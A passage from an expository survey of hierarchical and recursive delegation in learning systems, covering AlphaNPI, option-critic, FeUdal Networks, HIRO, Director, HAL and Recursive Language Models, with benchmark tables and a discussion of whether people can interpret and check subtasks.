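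Pierrot and colleagues succeeded with AlphaNPI, which needs no traces. Instead, a person gives each program a pre-condition that must hold before it starts and a post-condition that must hold when it stops. For instance, BUBBLESORT may start when both pointers are at the left end of the list, and it succeeds if the list is sorted when it stops. The reward is 1 if the post-condition holds and 0 otherwise. The person also assigns each program a level. A program may call only lower-level programs or, if the person allows recursion, itself. Training starts with the lowest-level programs and moves up a level once the current ones are reliable.

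AlphaNPI finds good sequences of calls by a method adapted from AlphaZero, a system that learned to play Go. Before each step it tries out many possible continuations in a simulator, guided by the network's estimates of which calls are promising, and then takes a step that the search favoured. Training moves the network's probabilities $\pi$ towards those of the search and its predicted reward $V$ towards the actual reward $r$:

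$$\ell = \sum_{\text{batch}} -\left(\pi^{mcts}\right)^{T} \log \pi + (V - r)^2$$

When AlphaNPI's search tries calling a program it has learned, it starts a new search for that program, with a fresh hidden state and the program's post-condition as the reward. If the callee fails its post-condition, AlphaNPI discards the whole attempt, because the caller's choices may have been correct. This removes much of the credit assignment problem, but it requires a person to write a post-condition for every callee.

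Pierrot and colleagues trained the looping version of bubble sort on lists of up to seven numbers and the recursive version on lists of up to four, then tested both on 40 random lists of each length.

| List length | Looping, with search | Looping, network alone | Recursive, with search | Recursive, network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 85% | 100% | 70% |
| 60 | 95% | 40% | 100% | 35% |
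| 100 | 40% | 10% | 100% | 10% |

With search, recursive AlphaNPI matched the networks that Cai and colleagues had trained on traces. Without search, it sorted only 10% of the longest lists, so the network had not learned a reliable algorithm, and search was correcting its mistakes during the test. Such correction requires a simulator and a test of success at the time of use, which many real tasks lack. AlphaNPI also depended on its subroutines. With only elementary moves and swaps, it sorted 42% of four-number lists and 1% of six-number lists.

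The recursive network did better on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pillars without putting a disk on a smaller one. After training on two disks, it solved puzzles with up to twelve, with or without search. Pierrot and colleagues also proved that a network that solves the two-disk puzzle by a particular sequence of eight steps will solve it for any number of disks. The network receives only five yes-or-no facts, and as long as its calls to itself succeed, these facts do not depend on the number of disks.

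People had shaped this recursion in advance by choosing the subtasks, and reinforcement learning chose the order of the calls. When the program calls itself, the environment removes the largest disk, so the network never has to work out what the smaller problem is. Pierrot and colleagues also reduced the reward for solutions in which a recursive program didn't call itself, because on small puzzles the search tended to find non-recursive solutions.

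### What remains without names, traces or tests

The program names in these systems are for human readers. The network receives only a list of numbers for each program and would work just as well if CARRY were called "program 3". In NPI, CARRY means carrying because the traces use that program exactly when a 1 has to go into the next column.

In AlphaNPI, tests define what each program means more loosely. If the test for RESET, the program that moves both pointers to the left end of the list, checked only the pointers, a RESET that also swapped two numbers would pass. Software can easily check each program locally against its post-condition, but the program's name is sure to describe only the behaviour that the test covers. *Learning Compositional Neural Programs for Continuous Control* (2020), which extended AlphaNPI, still relied on a pre-condition to start each program and a post-condition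 to reward it.

Other systems don't name their subroutines. In *Hierarchical Variational Imitation Learning of Control Programs* (2019), procedures call one another much as they do in NPI, but each is identified only by its position in a list. A reader can see that procedure 4 called procedure 7, but has to watch both run in many situations to guess what they do. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) describes a network that learns its own reusable building blocks, so there is no human-written list of subroutines to compare them with.

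Correct behavior can sometimes be guaranteed even without subroutines. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small networks on records of what an expert program read, wrote and did next. The records did not mark subroutine calls. From 250 records of decimal additions with at most three digits, a network learned to add numbers of 5,000 digits. Papazov and colleagues then extracted a compact table of states and rules from the trained network and proved that the table behaves exactly like the expert. Extending the proof to the network itself takes further assumptions, which they supported with experiments. A person can trust such a table without reading any subtask, but only for a task with a few symbols and an expert program to compare against.

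A language model that delegates real work usually has no expert program to learn from, and nobody has written tests for the subtasks it invents. Unlike NPI, it writes its requests in words, but when training rewards only the outcome, no trace or post-condition links those words to a particular subtask.

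## Subgoals discovered by hierarchical reinforcement learning

Hierarchical reinforcement learning trains agents to choose their own subtasks, without execution traces to copy. A high-level controller chooses a subtask every few steps, and a low-level controller turns it into individual moves. The two controllers correspond to caller and callee, although they are usually different networks rather than copies of one. Researchers have tried many versions of this idea on video games and simulated robots. In some versions, the reward alone determined the subtasks, so those experiments give early evidence on whether people can understand subtasks that nobody designed.

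### Options learned from reward

An option is a skill that can last for many steps. Formally, it has three parts:

$$\omega = (I_\omega, \pi_\omega, \beta_\omega)$$

$I_\omega$ is the set of states in which the option may start. The policy $\pi_\omega(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each move $a$ in state $s$, and $\beta_\omega(s)$ is the probability that the option stops on reaching $s$. In a building with four rooms, the option "go to the east door" might start anywhere in one room, move the agent towards the door and stop in the doorway. The high-level controller picks an option, the agent follows it until the option stops, and the controller picks again.

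Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, trained options without specifying what any of them was for. They set only the number of options and assumed that every option could start in any state. The agent learned how each option acts and when it stops.

To learn when to stop, the agent estimates two values. $Q(s, \omega)$ is the future reward it can expect in state $s$ if it carries on with option $\omega$, and $V(s)$ is what it can expect if the high-level controller picks afresh. When the agent arrives in a new state $s'$, its prospects are a mixture of the two:

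$$U(\omega, s') = (1 - \beta_\omega(s'))\,Q(s', \omega) + \beta_\omega(s')\,V(s')$$

If $\vartheta$ stands for the weights that determine $\beta$, training changes them in the direction

$$-\frac{\partial \beta_\omega(s')}{\partial \vartheta}\left(Q(s', \omega) - V(s')\right)$$

Training makes an option less likely to stop in states where continuing it is better than choosing again, and more likely to stop where continuing is worse. Each option learns its actions through an ordinary policy gradient on the reward for the whole task, so no option has a goal of its own.

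People could make sense of some of the resulting options. In the four-room building, options tended to stop near doorways. When Bacon and colleagues moved the goal after 1,000 episodes, the agent with options adapted faster than two agents without them. With two options in *Seaquest*, an Atari game about a submarine, one option specialised in upward moves and the other in downward moves.

### Two ways for options to collapse

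Bacon and colleagues also found that options got shorter during training. In theory an agent can solve any such task by choosing single moves, so long options earn no extra reward. The stopping rule makes this worse. If the controller always picks the option with the highest value, $V$ is the largest of the $Q$ values, so $Q - V$ is never positive, and training can make an option more likely to stop but never less likely. Because the estimates are noisy, even the best option will sometimes look second best, and each time it does, training makes it more likely to stop.

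Bacon and colleagues countered this by adding 0.01 to the difference. If two options are worth 10 and 9.995 in some state, their differences from the better option's value change from 0 and −0.005 to 0.01 and 0.005. Both are now positive, so both options learn to continue.

*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) describes two outcomes of training options purely on the task reward. The controller may change options at every step, and so make every small decision itself, or a single option may do the whole task. The second outcome is possible because every option trains on the same reward. An option that is slightly better early on probably also gets chosen more often, and so gets more practice.

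A language model that delegates could fail in similar ways, by starting a callee for every trivial step or handing the entire task to one callee. Developers of agent swarms have seen a related problem, serial collapse, in which the caller stops using callees in parallel.

Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, proposed a remedy for options that stop too soon, which was to charge the agent a deliberation cost $\eta$ every time it switches. Their reasoning was that choosing an option takes computation, while carrying on with one takes very little. If an option continues with probability $\kappa$ at each step and $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards, its expected discounted length is $1/(1-\gamma\kappa)$ and its average cost per step is

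$$(1 - \gamma\kappa)\,\eta$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the deliberation cost per step is $\eta$ for an option that always stops after one step and about $0.11\eta$ for one that continues 90% of the time. The cost adds $\eta$ to $Q - V$ in the stopping rule, so the earlier correction of 0.01 was a small deliberation cost.

Without a deliberation cost, the stopping probability soon rose to 100%. With one, the agent playing *Amidar*, a game on a grid of paths, kept the same option for long stretches and switched at certain intersections. The best settings raised the score on *Asterix* from 1,950 to 8,700 and on *Hero* from 2,625 to 20,100. Other settings did worse than no cost, with scores of 700 on *Asterix* and 0 on *Hero*. The right cost depends on the size of a game's rewards. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) replaces the fixed cost with one that the agent learns for each combination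 of state and option.

A deliberation cost doesn't prevent a single option from taking over, because an agent incurs the cost only when it switches options. If anything, the cost makes that outcome more likely, and Harb and colleagues tested only for options that stop too often. They also argue that longer options are easier to interpret because an agent can communicate an option's identifier without the details, but this helps only if the listener already knows what the identifier stands for.

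### Directions and target positions

Alternatively, the high-level controller can send an explicit target, and the low-level controller can earn a reward for reaching it. Different targets then require different behaviour, which makes both kinds of collapse less likely. The form of the target determines what a person can learn from it.

In FeUdal Networks, the high-level controller is called the Manager and the low-level controller the Worker. The Manager condenses what is on the screen into a list of numbers $s_t$, and its goal $g_t$ is a direction in the space of such lists. The Worker earns an extra reward for moving the state in that direction:

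$$r^I_t = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} \cos\left(s_t - s_{t-i},\; g_{t-i}\right)$$

The cosine is 1 when the state has changed exactly in the direction of the goal and −1 when it has changed in the opposite direction. The sum covers the last $c = 10$ steps.

Vezhnevets and colleagues train the Manager to learn which directions of change tend to be followed by high reward. They chose not to train the whole network at once by passing gradients from the Worker's moves back to the Manager, because this would deprive the goals of "any semantic meaning". A version that trained the Manager through the Worker got clearly lower scores.

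Vezhnevets and colleagues looked for situations that would show what the directions in the learned space meant, since a person can't read them directly. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with traps and rare rewards, they found the later frame that lay most nearly in the direction of each step's goal. The same few frames came up repeatedly, and two of them, at a ladder and a key, roughly matched subgoals that other researchers had written by hand. In *Seaquest*, they held one goal fixed for a whole episode and recorded where the submarine went. Different goals sent it to different parts of the screen, and one made it surface for air.

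The goal always influences the Worker's behaviour in this system, because the Worker's move probabilities come from multiplying its own output by a transformed version of the goal, and that transformation has no constant term that could replace the goal. However, a person may not be able to describe this influence. The Worker also still receives the game's own reward, so it can depart from the goal when doing so brings more reward.

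Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, did away with the learned space. In their system, HIRO, a goal is a desired change in what the agent directly observes. For a simulated four-legged robot, the observations that count are the positions of its body and limbs. The low-level controller earns more the closer the robot gets to the target:

$$r_t = -\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \rVert_2$$

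An observer can read HIRO's subgoals as a pose and a place. Nachum and colleagues drew the target next to the robot during a successful run, in which it pushed a block aside to reach its destination. HIRO reached the end of a maze in 99% of attempts. When the researchers replaced the observed positions with a learned representation like that of FeUdal Networks, success fell to zero. They had to rebuild FeUdal Networks because its code was not public, so the comparison is better evidence about these robot tasks than about learned goals in general.

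Even a readable goal can change its effect during training. The target "two metres forward" might make the robot fall over early on and walk later. To keep learning from old attempts, HIRO replaces each old goal with one for which the current low-level controller would probably have made the same moves. It compares ten candidates: the original goal, the change that actually occurred and eight random variations on that change. The high-level controller learns what each goal achieves with the current low-level controller, which may differ from what a person would expect from the goal's coordinates.

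HIRO's goals are readable largely because people chose which observations to use. *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls that choice "a type of oracle" and reports that HIRO did much worse when the agent's observations were images.

### Images and sentences

*Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) introduced Director, a system whose learned goals can be shown as images. Director learns a world model, a network that compresses camera images into lists of 1,024 numbers, predicts how these lists change and can turn them back into images. A second network compresses each list into a code of eight symbols with eight possible values each, which gives about 17 million possible codes. Every eight steps, the high-level controller picks a code, and the system expands it into a list of 1,024 numbers that serves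 as the goal. The low-level controller is rewarded for making the current state resemble that goal. In the standard version it gets no reward from the task itself, so it has less incentive to ignore the goal than the Worker in FeUdal Networks.

The world model can turn any such list into an image, so a person can see what the high-level controller is aiming for. In one maze, the goals showed a purple wall in the middle, then the object that gives the reward, and then the wall behind it. In *Crafter*, a game about gathering materials and surviving, they showed an inventory with more wood, then a cave as night approached. Hafner and colleagues describe such goals as semantically meaningful across all their domains.

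Some of the pictures are easy to misread. In another maze, the agent jumps to a random place each time it collects the reward object, and its goals showed the flash that accompanies the jump. Someone who saw only the picture might think the agent was trying to teleport. For a walking robot, the goals showed a body leaning forward with both feet off the ground. The numbers behind each image can also specify speed, which the image can't show, and Hafner and colleagues think these goals probably specified high speed too. Such a picture would not meet the condition of plain meaning, because the low-level controller receives more information than the observer sees.

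When goals are sentences, an observer can read them. In *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2019) built a simulated table with coloured objects that an agent can push around. An instruction describes an arrangement of objects, and a function $\Psi(s, g)$ returns 1 if sentence $g$ is true of scene $s$ and 0 if it isn't. In their system, HAL, the low-level controller learns to make sentences true. When it fails, the software looks for another sentence that is true of the resulting scene and trains the controller on the attempt as if that sentence had been the instruction.

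Jiang and colleagues then trained a high-level controller to solve longer tasks, such as sorting objects by colour, by choosing a new instruction every five steps. The controller picked from a list of 80 instructions, or 240 in a more varied setting, rather than writing its own, because the researchers found it difficult to generate coherent sentences by reinforcement learning. Their method, HAL, learned all three of the main tasks. An agent without a hierarchy learned two, and HIRO and option-critic learned none.

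The low-level controller could also follow some instructions it had never practised. Jiang and colleagues removed every instruction with the word "red" in its first half from training, then tested the controller on those instructions. It completed about 20 instructions per episode in training and 8 on the test, where random moves completed almost none. When they instead encoded the same sentences as lists of numbers that kept all the information but not the word structure, the controller completed 7.5 instructions per episode in training and 0.8 on the test.

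### Why subgoals help

Agents with subgoals often beat agents without them. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) attributes most of the benefit to better exploration, and finds that simpler exploration methods without a full hierarchy perform about as well. Better performance therefore may not mean that the subgoals capture something real about the task.

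Keeping to one direction for several steps could help an agent explore, even if it picks the direction at random. An agent that takes 1,000 steps on an open floor, each in a random direction, typically ends up about 32 steps from where it started ($\sqrt{1000}$). If it picks a new random direction only every ten steps, it typically ends up about 100 steps away ($10 \times \sqrt{100}$), so it is much more likely to come across a distant reward.

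A subgoal can therefore be useful even if a person could not name it, and a high score is weak evidence that the subgoals are meaningful. However, exploration may not explain everything. When Vezhnevets and colleagues cut the Manager's horizon from ten steps to one, scores fell less than after most of their other changes, so even very short-lived goals gave the Worker useful information.

HAL's results provide a different argument for meaningful goals, because sentences helped the low-level controller learn. But they seem to have helped because of their structure, in which a word contributes in the same way to many instructions. An invented language with that structure would presumably have worked as well, even though no person could have read it. When there were few instructions, a separate arbitrary code for each one worked at least as well as a sentence.

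### Three tests of an interpretable subgoal

If scores can't show whether subgoals are meaningful, researchers need to test this directly. One test is whether several people, working independently, give a subgoal roughly the same name. A second is whether someone who knows only that name can predict what the low-level controller will do in a new situation. A third is whether changing only the subgoal changes behaviour as the new subgoal's name implies.

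The third test is necessary because a subgoal's name can predict behaviour even if the subgoal has no effect on it. For example, Director's goals show a cave as night falls, and the agent hides. If the low-level controller had learned to hide in the dark whatever its goal, the cave goal would still predict the hiding. Testing whether the goal causes the hiding would require swapping in a different goal at dusk. Conversely, swapping goals without naming them first shows only that they affect behaviour.

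| System | Can people name the subgoal? | Does the name predict behaviour? | Does changing it have the expected effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option-critic | Some options, after watching them | No test reported | No test reported |
| FeUdal Networks | Some goals, after watching their effects | No test reported | Partly: different fixed goals gave different behaviour |
| HIRO | Yes, as a target pose | Indirect evidence from success on whole tasks | No test reported |
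| Director | Often, from the image | Only in the episodes shown | No test reported |
| HAL | Yes, as a sentence | Yes, for the final arrangement | Yes for familiar instructions, partly for new ones |

The researchers who built option-critic, FeUdal Networks and Director also chose the examples and named the subgoals. Their names are weaker evidence than agreement among independent observers, because people are good at finding a story that fits a picture. The *Seaquest* experiment came closest to a real intervention on a learned goal, but Vezhnevets and colleagues named the goals only after seeing what the submarine did, so the names were not tested as predictions.

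HAL has the best results, since a program checked whether each instruction was satisfied, including instructions with words in new positions. People also decided more in advance for HAL than for the other systems. They wrote the instructions, defined when each was satisfied, and trained the low-level controller on those definitions before any high-level task existed. The instructions kept their meaning because the reward for high-level tasks never changed the controller that carried them out.

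Even so, HAL's tests cover only the low-level controller. The high-level controller's reward depends on the final arrangement, so it might choose "put the red ball behind the cube" because the robot tends to knock a blue ball into place on the way. The low-level controller would correctly follow this plain English instruction, but a reader would misunderstand why it was chosen. To detect this, someone would have to substitute another instruction with the same side effect and see whether the plan still works.

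Jiang and colleagues suggest training the high-level and low-level controllers together as future work. The task reward could then also change how the low-level controller responds to a sentence, and the sentence could gradually lose its ordinary meaning.

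## Language models that call themselves on pieces of a long input

HAL's high-level controller had to pick its instructions from a list. Language models already write coherent sentences, so they can invent subtasks and describe them in words. The Recursive Language Model (RLM) of Zhang, Kraska and Khattab lets a model do this with inputs far longer than its context window. Most published results come from models not trained to work this way, so it is often hard to tell whether a poor result reflects a limit of the method or a lack of training.

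### Keeping the input outside the model

Normally a language model receives the question and the whole input in its context window. In an RLM, the software instead stores the input in a variable called `context` inside a Python session, which keeps its variables from one piece of code to the next. At first the model knows only the question, the type of data in the variable and its length in characters. It then works in a loop:

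1. The model writes some Python code, for example to print the first 500 characters or search for a word.
2. The software runs the code. If the code contains the command `llm_query(request)`, the software sends the request to another model instance and stores the return in a variable.
3. The software shows the model whatever the code printed, cutting off long output.
4. The model writes more code, or ends the attempt by giving an answer or naming a variable that contains it.

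The model can name a variable as its answer, which lets it return more text than it could write itself. In one task, the answer is every pair of users who meet some condition, and in one run the code produced 10,731 pairs.

In the basic version, callees at depth 1 only read a request and reply. For deeper trees, a second command starts a callee that has its own Python session and can make further calls. A caller's code can count its callees' replies or paste them into the next request without the caller reading them. The interface may therefore contain messages that no single model instance has read together.

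### A pageant winner in 8.3 million tokens

BrowseComp-Plus tests models with questions whose answers are spread over a large collection of documents. In one published run, GPT-5 received 1,000 documents totaling 8.3 million tokens. It had to find who won the beauty pageant at the thirteenth edition of a town festival named after a vegetable stew made with fish and a salty condiment.

GPT-5 started with a keyword search for "dinengdeng", the names of likely places and phrases such as "beauty pageant". Dinengdeng is a dish from the Philippines, which GPT-5 proposed from its training as a possible match for the dish in the question. One search result was in a promising article, which GPT-5 sent to a callee, the smaller GPT-5-mini. The callee returned the name Maria Dalmacio. GPT-5 then made two more calls to check. It used one to get the year, whether the festival was the thirteenth, and the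 pageant winner's full name, and the other to remove her middle name. The answer was correct, and the run cost about 8 cents.

A person could check these three calls by reading one article, but that wouldn't show whether GPT-5 had picked the right article. The keyword search ruled out almost all the other documents before any callee read them, and the checking calls used the same article again. If another town's festival had fitted the question better, the answer could have been wrong even if every return was correct. The composition condition therefore depends here on the search code, which is not part of any request or return.

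In another run, Qwen3-Coder had to list pairs of users based on the kinds of questions they had asked. It sent the questions to callees in batches of 100, received a label for each question, and built the correct list of pairs in code. It then repeated the process five times and wrote out a wrong answer of its own instead of returning the stored list. Someone who approved each call would have missed the mistake, because it happened after the last callee had returned.

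### Scores, input length and costs

Zhang and colleagues compared three tasks whose work grows differently with input length. Finding one hidden phrase takes about the same work at any length. The synthetic half of *Oolong* requires totals over a list, such as whether it has more questions about numbers than about definitions, so the work grows in proportion to the list. OOLONG-Pairs, a version they built, requires finding all matching pairs of users, whose number can grow with the square of the length. Inputs ranged from about 8,000 to a million tokens. When GPT-5 read the input directly, its performance fell faster on the tasks that needed more work as inputs grew. The RLM consistently did better than GPT-5 above about 16,000 tokens.

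On *Oolong*, using the RLM instead of direct reading raised GPT-5's score from 44 to about 56.5 and Qwen3-Coder's from 36 to 48, relative gains of 28.4% and 33.3%. The difference was much larger on OOLONG-Pairs, where the score combines the share of listed pairs that are correct with the share of correct pairs that are listed. Both models scored at most 0.1% when they read directly, but GPT-5 scored 58.0% as an RLM and Qwen3-Coder scored 23.1%.

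The RLM with GPT-5 cost an average of $0.99 per BrowseComp-Plus question. Sending all 6 to 11 million tokens to the cheaper GPT-5-mini would cost $1.50 to $2.75, if they fit in its context window. Across the tests, the median RLM run cost less than having the same model read the input directly, but the average run cost more because of a few long runs in which the model struggled to find an answer. RLM runs could also be very slow, because Zhang and colleagues' software made the calls one after another.

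The revised 2026 paper leads with different comparisons. With GPT-5, the RLM's median advantage across the four tests was 26% over an agent that repeatedly summarises what it has read, 130% over a coding agent that can make calls but has the input in its window, and 13% over Claude Code. Claude Code used Claude Opus 4.1, so the last comparison is also between different models. When Claude Code could also keep the input outside its window, its score rose from 0% to 84% on BrowseComp-Plus and from 12% to 62% on questions about large code repositories. Much of the RLM's advantage may therefore come from keeping the input outside the window.

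The revision also adds LongCoT-mini, a test of long reasoning whose problems have many parts that depend on one another. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 alone and as an RLM, each with and without hints on how to split up the problems.

| Problems solved | Alone | Alone, with hints | RLM | RLM, with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 37.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 27.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
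| Computer science | 40.4% | 32.0% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 19.1% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Chess | 36.6% | 30.0% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| All | 38.7% | 28.6% | 50.6% | 65.6% |

Without hints, the RLM did far worse than the lone model in mathematics and computer science. The hints told the caller to solve nothing itself and instead to get a list of subproblems from a callee, copy each one word for word into a request that makes sense on its own, and verify every answer before using it. These instructions come close to isolation and local checking, and they raised the RLM's score in every subject, so a decomposition that is easier to oversee doesn't have to perform worse. However, the hints also told callees to return a final value with no derivation, so a person could often check an answer only by solving the subproblem again.

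### Two small training runs

The hints suggest that GPT-5.2 could delegate better than it did by default, which is a reason to train models to delegate. To produce RLM-Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues trained the small model to imitate only the caller's side of the larger model's attempts, with one training example per turn. They reasoned that callees mostly do ordinary question answering, and that the hard part is learning how to use the Python session and when a call is useful. The attempts came from 750 tasks unrelated to the four tests. Training took 48 hours of computing time on an H100 chip.

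The median gain of 28%, which the paper's abstract calls an average, is the trained 8-billion-parameter model's improvement over the same model before training, with both working as RLMs. It therefore measures how much better the model got at using an RLM, not the benefit of using one. The trained model was also more than three times as fast because it made fewer mistakes and better decisions.

The reinforcement learning run trained the 4-billion-parameter model to find and reproduce one of two similar passages, for 150 steps with up to 20 turns per attempt. The model also improved on much longer inputs with eight such passages. But a few lines of Python can find and copy a passage without delegating, so the model may have learned to search better rather than to delegate better, and the reported scores don't distinguish between the two.

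This run had no imitation stage. A small model may often need one, since Zhang and colleagues found that untrained models of this size struggled with the coding, and a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. The research site alphaXiv has released a model of about the same size, *evidence-multi-rlm-sft-simplified-4b*. Its name refers to supervised fine-tuning, but the release includes no description of the training or its results.

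### How much the calls contribute

Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* that calls are not the main reason RLMs work. They reran three of the four tests with and without the command for making calls. An asterisk marks scores for which some or all inputs were too long to read directly.

| Caller and test | Direct reading | Code without calls | Code with calls |
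|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, code repositories | 20.0%* | 53.8% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0%* | 36.3% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder, *Oolong* | 36.0% | 39.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, code repositories | 24.0%* | 65.2% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5, BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0%* | 89.7% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5, *Oolong* | 44.0% | 50.5% | 53.0% |

On code repositories and BrowseComp-Plus, nearly all of the gain comes from code rather than calls. This is partly because the lone model couldn't load many of the inputs, so any method of reading them piece by piece would have helped. The calls matter more on *Oolong*, whose inputs fit into the window, and account for 6.6 of the 9.7 points gained with Qwen3-Coder. Alizadeh and colleagues left out OOLONG-Pairs, although Zhang and colleagues had found that calls are especially useful on such tasks, where a keyword search can't label the items.

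Calls lowered GPT-5's score on two of the three tests. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that a model which is already good with long inputs may not need calls. But GPT-5's calls went to GPT-5-mini, a weaker model. Qwen3-Coder called copies of itself, and calls helped it on every test. Its results are therefore more relevant to whether a model benefits from delegating to copies of itself.

These differences are also small because the *Oolong* and code repository tests have only 50 tasks each, so six points correspond to about three tasks. On code repositories, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-Coder did best without calls, while Alizadeh and colleagues found that it did better with them.

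The alternative that Alizadeh and colleagues propose, SRLM, makes eight attempts at each question and keeps those that give the most common answer. Among these it chooses the attempt $p$ with the highest score

$$s(p) = \mathrm{Len}(p) \sum_{t} \log\frac{\nu_t}{100}$$

where $\mathrm{Len}(p)$ is the length of the attempt in tokens and $\nu_t$ is the confidence, up to 100, that the model states at step $t$. The logarithms are never positive, so the score favours attempts that are short and confident. As the formulas stand, this last choice can't change the answer, because all the remaining attempts already agree. It could matter only if the vote is tied or the attempts word the same answer differently.

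Without calls, SRLM roughly equalled the RLM with calls on two of the three tests with Qwen3-Coder and beat it on BrowseComp-Plus, with 50.1% against 37.1%. SRLM's eight attempts run in parallel and take little extra time, but they use far more computation than the RLM's single attempt. Allowing calls within SRLM raised Qwen3-Coder's scores by a further 5.9 to 9.6 points.

The RLM often did worse than direct reading on inputs under 131,000 tokens. Across a wider range of tasks, calls helped more with code and structured data than with dialogues and documents. In a dialogue, the meaning of one passage can depend on a distant passage that is missing from the part of the text given to a callee.

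### When models don't know how to use their callees

The AI company Prime Intellect, whose software Zhang and colleagues used for both training runs, also tested models without such training. Its *Recursive Language Models: the paradigm of 2026*, published in January, compared GPT-5-mini working alone with GPT-5-mini working as an RLM, on 50 tasks of each of four kinds. The RLM called fresh instances of the same model.

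On *Oolong*, the results depended on the type of text. When the items came with labels, GPT-5-mini made no calls and got perfect scores by using pattern searches in code. On unlabelled synthetic lists, the RLM did worse than direct reading, and even worse when given a tip to rely on callees. On the role-playing transcripts, it did much better than direct reading, but the model reading directly could not accept the longest inputs, which exaggerates the difference.

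In mathematics, the RLM scored much lower than the lone model, even though both had the same Python tools and the RLM could have ignored its callees. Prime Intellect concludes that the model had become too used to the standard way of calling Python. The RLM did worse when told to use callees, and the few requests it sent them contained very little context.

Advice in the prompt was unreliable too. On web research, GPT-5-mini scored lower as an RLM than alone, but higher than alone when the prompt advised it to split the question among callees. GLM 4.6, an open model, nearly doubled its score by working as an RLM without this advice, but when given the advice it no longer made many calls and scored little more than half of what it did alone. Prime Intellect expects reinforcement learning to solve these problems, but left that training to future work.

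### More levels of calls

Letting callees make their own calls had mixed results for untrained models. For GPT-5, deeper call trees gave the best scores of any method on OOLONG-Pairs. Qwen3-Coder's average over the four tests fell slightly. Its score on Oolong dropped from 48% with one level of calls to 26% with two and 32% with three, although it reached 68% on BrowseComp-Plus with two levels. In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) reproduced the RLM with other open models and warned against too much recursion.

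Zhang and colleagues attribute Qwen3-Coder's decline to the code it wrote, which often had syntax errors that could leave an attempt without a usable answer. When callees also have to write code, each can fail in the same way and pass the failure up to its caller. For example, if a caller needs ten callees to succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability 0.95, the whole attempt succeeds only about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10}$).

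### What carries over to trained models

Training should help with such mistakes, much as correcting misused commands in the training data helped RLM-Qwen3-8B. Penalizing each call could also discourage needless calls like those Qwen3-Coder made. Results at depth 2 that stem from bad code or needless calls are therefore weak evidence of how a trained model would perform. Gandhi and colleagues have since trained a model whose callees can make calls of their own.

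Other findings probably do apply to trained models, because they depend on the task and not on the model's habits. Training can't make a call useful when a pattern search already gives a perfect answer, and it can't restore a distant passage that the request left out. A trained model could learn to avoid calls in such cases and use code or read the text directly. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* gives a formal reason to expect that recursion can still help on hard problems. It proves that any computable problem can be split into subtasks that each need exponentially less context, but not that a model will find such a split.

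Researchers could measure the value of learned calls by training two copies of the same model on the same tasks with equal computation, one with the command for making calls and one without. None of the RLM experiments included this comparison. The tests that removed the command used models that had not been trained to use it, and all the training runs kept the command.

If trained models come to rely on code for most of the work, oversight has to cover the code as well as their calls to themselves, as in the pageant example.

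## What recursion adds when each call sees only a short context

Experiments with untrained models can't show how much recursion would help a model that delegated perfectly. Yang, Srebro and Li answer a version of that question mathematically in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, they and David McAllester then asked whether a short context also changes what a model learns. The system in both papers is simpler than the Python-based RLM because it has no code and no outside storage for the input.

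### Calls, returns and a stack

In this system a language model can write two special commands, call and return. The software keeps a stack, which is a list of texts running from the original task to the newest callee. The model sees only the last text in the list. When a caller has written $y$ and then calls a copy with request $q$, the software removes the request from the caller's text and makes it the entire context of the callee:

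$$[\ldots,\; y\;\text{call}(q)] \;\to\; [\ldots,\; y,\; q]$$

The callee writes some working $z$ and returns an answer $a$. The software then deletes the callee's text and adds only the answer to the caller's:

$$[\ldots,\; y,\; q\,z\;\text{return}(a)] \;\to\; [\ldots,\; y\,a]$$

The attempt ends when the call handling the original task returns. In the basic version, the caller receives an answer, but its context no longer contains the request it sent. Yang, Srebro and Li therefore define one variant in which the caller's context keeps a copy of the request, and another in which every callee's context also includes the original task.

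Local space is the length of the longest text on the stack, which has to fit in the context window. Global space is the total length of all the texts on the stack, most of which the software can store elsewhere until the model needs them again.

Suppose a model searches a tree in which every node has two children, down to 20 levels below the root. The tree has $2^{21} - 1 = 2{,}097{,}151$ nodes. Each call examines one node, calls a copy on the left child, waits, calls a copy on the right child and returns. Only the contexts on the path from the root to the current node are open, so there are never more than 21. If each context takes 100 tokens, the model never processes more than 100 tokens at once, and the software never stores more than 2,100. A chain of thought, in which the model writes all its working into one text, would grow to about 210 million tokens.

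A model working in a single context could get most of this saving without recursion by erasing its notes on each finished branch and keeping only those on the current path. It would then need about 2,100 tokens. Recursion reduces this to 100, and the difference grows with the depth of the tree.

### How much a given context length allows

The main theorem compares context length with computing time. Let $n$ be the length of the task and $S(n)$ the context length, with $S(n) \geq n$. $\mathsf{TIME}(T)$ is the set of yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in $T$ steps. $\mathsf{RM}(S)$ is the set that a recursive model can solve with contexts of length $S$ and no limit on the number or depth of calls. Then

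$$\mathsf{TIME}\left(2^{O(S(n))}\right) \subseteq \mathsf{RM}\left(O(S(n))\right)$$

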